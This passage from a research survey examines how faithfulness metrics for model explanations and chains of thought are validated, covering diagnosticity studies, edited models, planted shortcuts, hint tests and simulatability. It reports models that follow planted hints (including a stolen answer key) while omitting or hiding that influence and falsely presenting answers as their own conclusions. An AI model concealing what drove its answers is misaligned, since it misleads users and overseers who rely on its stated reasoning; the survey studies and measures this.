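The choice of replacement can change what a metric measures, even when the model is too simple to behave erratically on strange inputs. Suppose a score is 2 × a + 0.5 × b, and for one input a = 0.1 and b = 1. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 0.5, so b is more important by this test. But an adversary who can move each feature by up to 0.1 can lower the score by 0.2 through a and only 0.05 through b, which makes a more important. Both results are exact, but the first measures contribution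 and the second measures sensitivity. The same difference separated SHAP from plain gradients on OpenXAI's credit model.

The two alterations in ICE can be read in the same way, since deletion tests whether the highlighted words are enough on their own and replacement tests whether they outweigh other text. ICE also reports a clearer example from a preliminary test of chains of thought on 50 mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, removing the individual words ranked as important had little effect (0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing whole reasoning steps had a large one (0.80). A better way of deleting words would not close this gap, because a word and a reasoning step are different things to remove.

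## Whether a metric can be checked against a known answer

Metrics that agree may share an error, so a better check uses pairs of explanations in which the more faithful one is already known. Researchers could then count how often a metric gives that explanation the better score. A shared benchmark needs this check too, because a leaderboard built on a metric that fails it would not establish which explanations are more faithful. Such pairs are hard to get because nobody can write out the correct explanation of an ordinary model's answer.

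### Random explanations as the worse half of each pair

Chan and colleagues (Chan, Kong and Liang, who found the "conflicting preferences", not the team behind UNIREX) made the first attempt in 2022. They defined the diagnosticity of a metric F as how often it scores a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one. For two explanations u and v of the same output,

diagnosticity(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

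A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. If F gives both explanations the same score, the pair counts as a failure.

For v, they gave every word a random importance between 0 and 1, independent of the model. For u, they used an attribution from LIME, occlusion or a gradient-based method. They considered u very likely, but not certain, to be better than v in any particular pair. They proved that if the chance that u is not better is below ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

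The experiment used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Metric | What it checks | BERT | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability when the top words go | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability when only the top words stay | 73.6% | 75.1% |
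| Monotonicity | Whether probability rises with importance as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether removing more important words lowers the probability more | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of words | How many top words must go before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Single-word flip | Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also took little computation. Each needed at most five model queries per explanation, while monotonicity and correlation needed one per word, or 193 on average for long film reviews.

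The order near the top is uncertain because nobody measured ε. Comprehensiveness led monotonicity by 3.4 points on BERT, so the proof guarantees that order only if ε is below about 1.7%. Real attributions may do worse than random ones more often than that. Basu and Chakraborty later found that for some combinations of model, task and method, the highlighted words did worse than random words, though they tested larger models and their test is itself a metric. Comprehensiveness may also score high partly because LIME and occlusion delete words, as it does. A benchmark also has to separate one real method from another, which is much harder than separating a real method from noise.

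A second study, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023), soon cast doubt on the numbers. It used five attribution methods on four tasks to measure diagnosticity for comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and "soft" versions of both, which, like EvalxNLP's, only partly blank out each word.

| Metric | Range across attribution methods | Range across tasks |
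|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.358 to 0.428 | 0.315 to 0.434 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.514 to 0.561 | 0.406 to 0.649 |
| Sufficiency | 0.294 to 0.400 | 0.282 to 0.385 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.441 to 0.480 | 0.294 to 0.560 |

Zhao and Aletras concluded that diagnosticity varies more by task than by attribution method. For soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, the spread across tasks is five to seven times as wide as the spread across methods. It is also wider for ordinary comprehensiveness, but for ordinary sufficiency the two spreads are about equal. A metric validated on one task may therefore need validating again on another. Soft comprehensiveness had the highest average diagnosticity of the four metrics, at 0.529, but fell below 0.5 on short film reviews and on reading comprehension.

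The two studies also report conflicting results on the same data. With BERT on short film reviews, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 75% in the first study and 41% in the second. In the second, Zhao and Aletras used no attribution method that works by deleting words, which removes one advantage for comprehensiveness. They also set comprehensiveness to zero whenever the model's probability rose, which can produce ties that count as failures. Either change might explain the gap, and neither is related to the metric's quality.

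### Two edited versions of one model

Random numbers can serve as the bad explanation when testing a metric for attributions, but random text is a poor test of a metric for written explanations because any metric could reject it as nonsense. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this with what they call causal diagnosticity. They use pairs of fluent, sensible explanations, each of which fits a different edited version of the same model. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", the test works as follows.

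1. Edit the model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France. Make a second version that treats London as the capital.
2. Both versions should now answer "no", for different reasons. The explanation that fits the first is "No, because Berlin is the capital of France", and the one that fits the second names London.
3. Choose one version to test, say the Berlin one, and have the metric score both explanations against it.
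4. Count a success if the Berlin explanation gets the higher score.

Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which a metric succeeds. Because the two versions give the same answer, a metric cannot succeed by measuring which answer an explanation supports.

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this plan. The fact-checking task works like the Paris example. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One version of the model can use the fact that both cities are capitals, while the other can use only the fact that each city is in its country. In the counting task, the model might have to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it remains two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. The last task uses multi-hop questions, which take several steps of reasoning.

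They tested seven metrics on two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The metric CC-SHAP has two rows because it applies both to reasoning written before the answer and to explanations written after it. Each cell gives the result for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| Metric | What the researchers do | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut a third of the reasoning | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
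| Filler Tokens | Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | Swap a word for its opposite | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the reasoning | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP (before) | Compare which input words drive the answer and the reasoning | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
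| CC-SHAP (after) | The same, for an explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | See if the explanation helps a second model predict the answer | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual Edits | Insert a random word into the question | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

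A larger change in the model's answer counts as more faithful for the first three metrics, but for Paraphrasing a smaller change does, since rewording should not affect the answer.

No metric scored significantly above chance (0.50) in all eight cases. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight but significantly so in only five, with a best score of 0.609. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-hop questions. That result is weaker evidence than it looks because the task had only 200 questions, compared with 1,000 each for the counting and analogy tasks, so a metric needed about 0.57 to be significant.

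### What ties do to the score

Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, in the last two rows, score near zero, while a coin toss would get 0.50. Their outputs are yes-or-no, or nearly so, and were usually the same for both explanations in a pair. The scores are low because a tie counts as a failure, not because the metrics ranked the pairs backwards.

A tie is almost unavoidable for Counterfactual Edits. The test inserts a random word into the question, and an explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations in advance, so neither explanation in a pair would mention the inserted word except by chance. The zeros in that row therefore give no information about the metric.

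Suppose a metric scores 100 pairs and gets 8 right, 2 wrong and 90 tied. Its diagnosticity is 0.08. If each tie counts as half a success, the figure is 0.08 + 0.90/2 = 0.53. Among the ten pairs it did separate, it was right 80% of the time. All three numbers are correct, but they would lead to different decisions. The metric is unsuited to comparing two similar explanations, but it may be worth trusting for the few pairs it separates. Only the first number is comparable with the published ones, and it should not be judged against the 0.50 baseline.

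Single-word flip has the same problem in the 2022 ranking. It can succeed only when removing the top word changes the answer, which Chan and colleagues cite as happening at most 14% of the time for leading attribution methods. They note that the metric is therefore insensitive to up to 86% of explanations, yet they still treat its score of about 0.1 as unacceptably low.

Zaman and Srivastava measured the effect by comparing yes-or-no versions of four metrics with graded versions, which use the size of the change in the model's probability. These are the results for Qwen on fact-checking.

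| Metric | Yes-or-no version | Graded version |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.030 | 0.752 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.008 | 0.824 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.074 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.561 |

They conclude that graded metrics are more diagnostic. That seems right for Early Answering and Filler Tokens on this task. But Adding Mistakes rose from 0.074 to 0.493, which is about chance level. Grading removed its ties without making it any better at distinguishing between the explanations. These results give some support to Jacovi and Goldberg's case for degrees of faithfulness, but less than the jump in scores suggests.

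### Whether the edits supply a known answer

The method depends on the edited model reasoning as the editors intended. In the main experiments, "editing" meant putting the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to use it, without changing the model's weights. Because the prompt names Berlin, an explanation that names London contradicts it, and a metric could succeed just by detecting that contradiction.

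Supplying a fact also doesn't ensure that the model uses it. One multi-hop question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The researchers change the number of Genghis Khan's children from sixteen to seven in one version and to eleven in the other. The answer should still be "yes" in both, because Caesar had three. But a model could ignore the number of children and answer "yes" based on the familiar claim that Genghis Khan has a vast number of descendants. Neither explanation would then be faithful, so the pair would have no right answer.

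Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. If an edit worked, the explanation that fits it should usually have the lower perplexity. This was almost always true on fact-checking, but less often on multi-hop questions and counting. On analogies it was true less than half the time, which they attribute to conflict with well-known facts such as which city is the capital of France. The labels on the analogy task are therefore doubtful. That task produced both the highest score in the table, 0.939 for CC-SHAP on Gemma, and one of the lowest CC-SHAP scores, 0.318 on Qwen. Even when an edit passes the check, this shows only that the explanation is likely under the model, not that the model reached its answer that way.

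They also repeated the tests on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into the weights, leaving out the multi-hop questions because they do not fit MEMIT's format. They report that the results agree strongly with those from prompt edits, with correlations across the metrics of 0.91 on fact-checking, 0.90 on analogies and 0.96 on counting. Most of this agreement comes from Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits, which score near zero under either kind of editing because of ties. Without those two metrics, the published figures give correlations of −0.37 on fact-checking, 0.89 on analogies and 0.15 on counting. The results therefore agree only on analogies, where the prompt edits had failed their own check.

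Most of the explanations were synthetic: the researchers wrote them to state the edited fact. This ensures that the two explanations differ where they should, but real explanations are vaguer. When Qwen wrote its own, many of those for analogies and counting did not mention the edit. The correlation between results from synthetic and model-written explanations is 0.90 on fact-checking, but it drops to −0.40 without the two near-zero metrics.

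### Planted shortcuts

Another way to know the answer is to train a model to rely on something chosen in advance. Researchers might add the word "Tuesday" to most of the positive film reviews in a training set and to none of the negative ones. If the trained classifier labels almost any review positive once it contains "Tuesday", they know what it relies on. For a positive review that contains the word, "Tuesday" is a more faithful rationale than "superb, moving", and a metric that scores "Tuesday" lower has failed. SynScore in M4 uses the same approach with patches painted on photographs, but it tests explanation methods, not metrics.

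Planting a shortcut changes the model's weights through ordinary training, so no instruction in the prompt can reveal the answer. Researchers still know only part of what the model relies on, because adding "Tuesday" to negative reviews can show that the classifier uses the word but not that it uses nothing else. They have to run the test with the added word because a model can ignore a shortcut in its training data.

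*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) applies the idea to step-by-step reasoning. Its researchers trained models on synthetic problems, some of which contained a shortcut that let the model skip an intermediate step, and tracked several measures of unfaithfulness during training. One measure, based on consistency, was higher on the shortcut problems than on the whole dataset throughout training. Another indicated that the model relied less on the intermediate step in the shortcut problems. Both differences are in the direction expected of a valid metric. However, the researchers compared averages over two sets of problems, so the results don't show that the measures could identify a single unfaithful chain of reasoning.

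A hospital could use the same approach on its own data by training a copy of its diabetes classifier on notes with a planted marker, confirming that the copy relies on the marker, and discarding any metric that doesn't score the marker above other explanations. Because the copy would share the original's design and most of its data, this would be a closer test than anyone else's benchmark. But a single planted word is unusually easy to detect. The real classifier may combine dozens of weak signs scattered through a note, so a metric that works on the copy could still fail on the real classifier.

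### From altered models to ordinary ones

For two of their metrics, Zaman and Srivastava's fact-checking results can be used to check whether success on one altered model carries over to another. This is worth checking before asking whether success carries over to ordinary models.

| Model and set-up | Filler Tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, new fact in the prompt | 0.824 | 0.561 |
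| The same, with explanations the model wrote | 0.475 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 7B, new fact in the weights | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 7B, trained to follow instructions | 0.299 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 32B, trained to follow instructions | 0.327 | 0.522 |
| Qwen 72B, trained to follow instructions | 0.442 | 0.754 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.280 | 0.563 |

Filler Tokens has the best score on this task in the main results, but its score falls below chance with every change of set-up. Even training the same 7B model to follow instructions lowers it from 0.824 to 0.299. Paraphrasing's scores vary less but are rarely far from 0.50.

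On counting, the two metrics moved in opposite directions as the model grew. Paraphrasing rose from 0.741 at 7B to 0.936 at 72B, while Filler Tokens fell from 0.330 to 0.084. A graded metric seldom ties, so 0.084 probably means that Filler Tokens scored the wrong explanation higher about nine times in ten. This may be because an explanation that contradicts the prompt disturbs the model's answer. Replacing that explanation with dots then changes the answer a lot, which Filler Tokens counts as a sign of faithfulness. If so, Paraphrasing succeeds on this task because it gives stable explanations higher scores, whether or not they are the real reason for the answer.

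The ranking also changed between versions of the study. These figures come from the first version, in which Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric. In the revised version, Filler Tokens was best overall. *CASE* (2026), which describes a method for making chains of thought more faithful, cites the study as the reason for using Filler Tokens and Early Answering as its main tests. A team that had read the first version might have chosen other tests and reached a different conclusion about the same training method.

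Ordinary models can supply known answers when a task's outputs reveal which intermediate steps the model must have computed. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed such tasks in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* and labelled chains of thought by comparing them with those steps, without editing the model or asking people how honest the text looks. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains from ten models on 13 tasks. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. AUROC resembles diagnosticity, except that the two chains can answer different questions and a tie counts as half.

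Most of the metrics were close to chance and did worse on longer chains. The best reached 0.70 on whole chains, and a different one reached 0.59 on single steps. Neither did well in the other's setting, and both required a lot of computation. This is the most direct evidence on ordinary models, and it agrees with the poor results on edited ones. It covers only tasks where the output reveals the steps, which excludes most of what people ask language models to do. Open-ended questions still need labels from another source. FaithCoT-Bench, by Shen and colleagues, used experts' judgements of the text to test eleven detection methods.

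Metrics can also be compared with interventions inside a network. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) replaced the internal activity behind a stated reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed to match. By this strict standard, about three-quarters of the steps affected the answer. A metric that edited the text of the same steps gave a higher figure in every condition, with the largest gap on the easiest questions. The paper advises treating scores from text editing as upper bounds. It studied two small models from one family on simple synthetic look-ups. The two tests are also not quite equivalent, because a model can read an edit to its text but not a change to its internal activity.

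*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because conclusions vary with the task and the model. Known answers are still useful for ruling metrics out. If a metric cannot tell Berlin from London when the edit has been shown to work and ties are counted fairly, it should not be trusted on a harder case. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because every known answer so far comes from a model or task that someone simplified so that the answer would be known.

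## Whether explanations in words can be scored on the same scale

Most of the metrics described so far were designed for attributions and rationales, which point to parts of the input. An explanation in words can also argue for an answer, leave out a cause, or mention a cause and deny that it mattered. A benchmark for every kind of explanation would need a definition of faithfulness that covers these cases too.

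Suppose the hospital asks a language model whether a patient has diabetes, and the model answers no. A nurse then adds "I think she is diabetic" to the note. The model now writes that the patient's thirst and weight loss point to diabetes, then answers yes. Researchers use "faithful" in three senses, and this explanation can be faithful in one sense but not in another.

- Mention: the text must name what influenced the answer. This one fails, because it leaves out the nurse's remark.
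- Dependence: the answer must depend on the text. This one passes if the model would have stuck to "no" without writing it.
- Prediction: the text must help an observer predict the model's other answers. This one passes if a doctor who reads it can better predict what the model will say about similar patients.

| Reading | Attribution | Self-explanation written after the answer | Chain of thought |
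|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Dependence | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Prediction | Applies | Applies | Applies |

An answer can't depend on text the model wrote after it, so faithfulness can't be defined for all explanations as whether the answer depends on the explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) call this dependence "causal faithfulness" and distinguish it from "explanatory faithfulness", which is whether the text reflects how the model decided.

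### The hint test

Researchers usually test for mention by planting a hint.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought admits the hint's influence.

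faithfulness rate = switched cases whose text admits the hint / all switched cases

A widely cited 2025 study by Chen and colleagues reported faithfulness rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes these as results for six kinds of hint, planted in questions from two exam-style datasets. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), instead describes the 39% as the result for sycophantic hints, which appeal to someone's opinion.

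The difference matters because the rate varies greatly with the hint. When Young repeated the test on 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, one judge classified 79.4% of texts as admitting a hint from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% as admitting a hint that the model had chosen the same answer before. An average therefore depends on the mix of hints and gives more weight to those that cause more switches. That judge's overall rate was 69.7%, but giving five kinds of hint equal weight would lower it to 63.3%.

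The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. With four options, a model that changes its answer at random will pick the hinted one about a third of the time. In those cases the explanation should not mention the hint, but the test would count the omission as unfaithful.

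Because the test ignores cases where the hint had no effect, a model could score 100% by mentioning every hint it sees. Cheah and colleagues prevent this by measuring the correlation between whether an added phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a phrase changes the answer in 30 of 100 cases, and the model mentions it in 24 of those and in 14 of the other 70. The hint test would give 24/30 = 80%, while the correlation is 0.57. Mentioning the phrase every time would raise the hint test score to 100% and lower the correlation to zero.

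### Three classifiers on the same texts

Someone, or some program, has to decide whether a text admits the hint. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched cases.

- A keyword search looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and judged 74.4% of the texts faithful.
- A two-stage pipeline accepted every keyword match and passed the remaining texts to a panel of three language models, which voted. It judged 82.6% faithful.
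- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged every text by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It judged 69.7% faithful.

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor favours the answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency (the model chose it before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata (a tag contains an answer key) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
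| Grader (the marking system expects it) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical (someone got the key without permission) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(The table leaves out the keyword search because its published rates by hint type average about 82%, which conflicts with its overall rate of 74.4%.)

For sycophancy, the pipeline accepted 883 texts that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the pipeline rejected. In a typical disputed text, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question and says that it also arrived at B. The pipeline accepts this text because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because it presents the answer as the model's own conclusion.

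Young considers both verdicts defensible, but if faithfulness means accuracy, Sonnet's verdict is better. The model gave a different answer before the professor was added to the prompt, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The pipeline also mixes two standards, since a text with a keyword passes for mentioning the hint, while a text without one passes only if the panel decides that its answer relied on the hint.

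The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, but with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

The pipeline scores DeepSeek-R1 at 94.8% and Sonnet scores it at 74.8% on the same 1,193 cases, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the choice of classifier. Young lists other possible reasons why both figures are higher than Chen and colleagues' 39%: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as admitting a hint.

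Young attributes the disagreement to different definitions rather than measurement error. The sycophancy cases support this, but Young can't rule out error elsewhere without human labels. For example, Sonnet accepted one text because it read the phrase "expected format" as an indirect reference to the answer key in the metadata. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) did check its judge against human labels and found serious errors. The judge agreed with the labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts it flagged as admitting the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. Agreement can be high despite these errors if most texts don't admit the hint. That judge was a smaller model than Sonnet, so Sonnet's error rate may differ.

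The result also depends on which text researchers examine. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but replies to multiple-choice questions may be too short to include reasons. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

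### What a missing mention shows

Zaman and Srivastava, who also devised causal diagnosticity, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything a large network does, so it may describe part of the reasoning accurately and omit the hint. When they ran the test on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful for every model, dataset and kind of hint. They then looked for signs that these chains were faithful in some other sense.

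One check, Filler Tokens, replaces the chain with dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of chains passed in many settings, and 60% passed in one. Another check trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and counts the whole chain as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable chains passed in every setting. These results are weak support because the forgetting test is lenient, requiring only one step of many to change the answer, and because an earlier study by the same authors found that Filler Tokens often fell below chance when the set-up changed.

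They also argue that a model which omits the hint on one run may mention it on another. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains that switched to the hinted answer would mention the hint. With a professor's hint, this chance was nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, and they take the rise with k as a sign of incompleteness. But this chance rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentioned it in only 13% of runs, the chance over 16 runs would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, though a user normally sees only one run.

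Extra samples made little difference for the three small models when the hint was instead a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. Their explanations almost never acknowledged these hints, so a lack of space is unlikely to be why they left them out.

An explanation can still be incomplete without being unfaithful. "Her thirst and weight loss point to diabetes" could be a true but partial account of the model's decision, while "I relied only on her symptoms" would be false. Whether the partial account is good enough depends on its use. A doctor deciding how far to trust a second opinion needs to know that it came from the nurse. A US credit notice must include every principal reason, so an omission this large would probably make it inaccurate.

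### Whether the answer depends on the text

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. Here x is the question, xₕ is the question with the hint, c is the chain written without the hint, cₕ is the chain written with it, and p is the probability of the hinted answer.

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

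Suppose the diabetes model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 with the original note and chain. Adding the nurse's remark but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.25. Keeping the original note but using the new chain about thirst and weight loss raises it from 0.05 to 0.60, so the indirect effect is 0.55. The remark therefore affects the answer mostly through the new chain, which doesn't mention the nurse.

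With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata tags, and smaller for black squares. Chains that omit a hint can therefore help to produce the answer, so not all of them are written to justify a choice already made. They can still be inaccurate, because a hint can lead a model to write a one-sided argument that then determines the answer.

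*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes three requirements for a chain of thought. C is the chain, P is the prompt and A is the answer.

- Sufficiency: the chain determines the answer. They measure this by how uncertain a second model is about the answer when it reads only the chain.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds no further information about the answer.
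- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

(This is a third meaning of "sufficiency", different from both the fall in a model's score and Dasgupta and colleagues' probability.)

To measure completeness and necessity, they block the model's access to either the prompt or the chain when it answers. They then compare the resulting answer probabilities with the normal ones using D(p‖q), the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, which is zero when p and q match.

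KL-DE = D(p(A given P and C) ‖ p(A given C)), where lower is better for completeness

KL-Nec = D(p(A given P and C) ‖ p(A given P)), where higher is better for necessity

For example, suppose the diabetes model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.90 when it can use both the note and the chain, 0.50 with only the chain and 0.85 with only the note. Then KL-DE is 0.37 and KL-Nec is 0.01. The chain is neither complete nor necessary, because the model's answer depends almost entirely on the note.

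Jia and colleagues also define a gradient-based version of each measure. Grad-DE is the share of the answer's sensitivity that is due to the words in the prompt, and Grad-Nec is the share due to the words in the chain.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models whose answers had switched to match a hint. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. As expected, the sufficiency measure and both gradient measures gave Qwen3-8B the better score. KL-Nec gave the better score to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so Jia and colleagues call it unreliable on its own. They also found KL-DE can be misleading when a model is nearly certain of its answers, because its score then varies with that certainty. They therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

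This check is weak evidence because it ranks only two models, so a useless measure would get the order right half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also shares of the same total, so one usually falls when the other rises, and their agreement adds little. Grad-Nec probably also favours long chains, because it adds up sensitivity over words. If every word mattered equally, and leaving aside the words of the answer, a 100-word note and a 100-word chain would each get half the total. With the same note, a 900-word chain would get 90%, even if it contained no more information.

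A more basic problem is that a chain can meet all three requirements with invented reasons. If it ends with "so the answer is yes", that sentence alone can determine the answer and make the note redundant. Changing that sentence would also change the answer, even if the chain never mentions the nurse. Dependence can therefore show that a model did not ignore its chain of thought, but not that the chain is a true account of how the model reached its conclusion.

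### Whether the text helps to predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their metric on simulatability. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

1. Give the model a record, such as a patient's details, and collect its answer and explanation.
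2. Choose another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Ask a second model to predict the first model's answer to the new record, once with the explanation and once without it. It sees the first model's original answer both times.
4. Compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

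If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, so they corrected a net 30% of the errors. Because the predictor already knows the original answer and has to predict a different one, an explanation that only repeats the answer doesn't improve its accuracy. This avoids the label leakage that Lyu and colleagues warned about.

The gains were positive for all 18 models. Averaged over five predictors, they ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11.0% to 36.5% when normalised. They varied by dataset, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

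No explanation can achieve a gain of 100% if the model's answers are partly random. To find the maximum possible gain, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most likely answer. Qwen3-32B gained 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B gained 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. The raw gains are nearly equal, but dividing each by its maximum gives 46% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. As with AOPC, a fair comparison between models requires knowing the range of scores each can attain.

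Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them mislead. For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors made a wrong prediction after seeing between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

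An explanation can improve predictions of a model's outputs without describing how the model works. For example, "It returns the list in order" is enough to predict every output of both insertion sort and merge sort, but it doesn't describe how either one sorts. Mayne and colleagues tested for a similar problem by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family (such as Qwen 3 or GPT-5) that had given the same answer.

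| Models explained | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

They emphasise that a model's own explanations always did better than borrowed ones, and take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no part in the answers. Different models may reason alike, so a borrowed explanation could happen to be accurate, or any sensible explanation may remind the predictor which features usually matter. The normalised gain can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the difference of roughly 2 to 4 points between own and borrowed explanations is better evidence of faithfulness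 than the total gain.

Using real records makes the test more realistic, but it can miss false explanations when features are correlated. Suppose a model refuses loans because of applicants' postcodes, but its explanation cites their incomes. If poorer applicants mostly live in the refused postcodes, the false explanation will still predict the model's answers well. Only pairs of applicants who differ in just one of the two features would expose it, and real data may contain few of them.

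Prediction is still the most practical basis for a common scale because it applies to all three kinds of explanation. Researchers could give a predictor an attribution, a self-explanation or a chain of thought for the same answer and compare how much each improves its predictions. The scale would measure how much each explanation reveals about the model's behaviour to a particular predictor on a particular set of inputs.

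### The case against testing self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because large language models break Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions. The model assumption is hard to apply when the same model gives different answers and explanations on different runs. The prediction assumption requires similar inputs, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two texts that look the same to a person may not be similar to the model. For the linearity assumption, they repeat the objection that deleting words is an unreliable test.

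They also raise a problem with tests that use text the model wrote. Language models can favour their own writing, so a model might give the intended answer for an edited CV because it wrote the edit, not because it had explained its criteria correctly. This would weaken Madsen and colleagues' results for counterfactual explanations.

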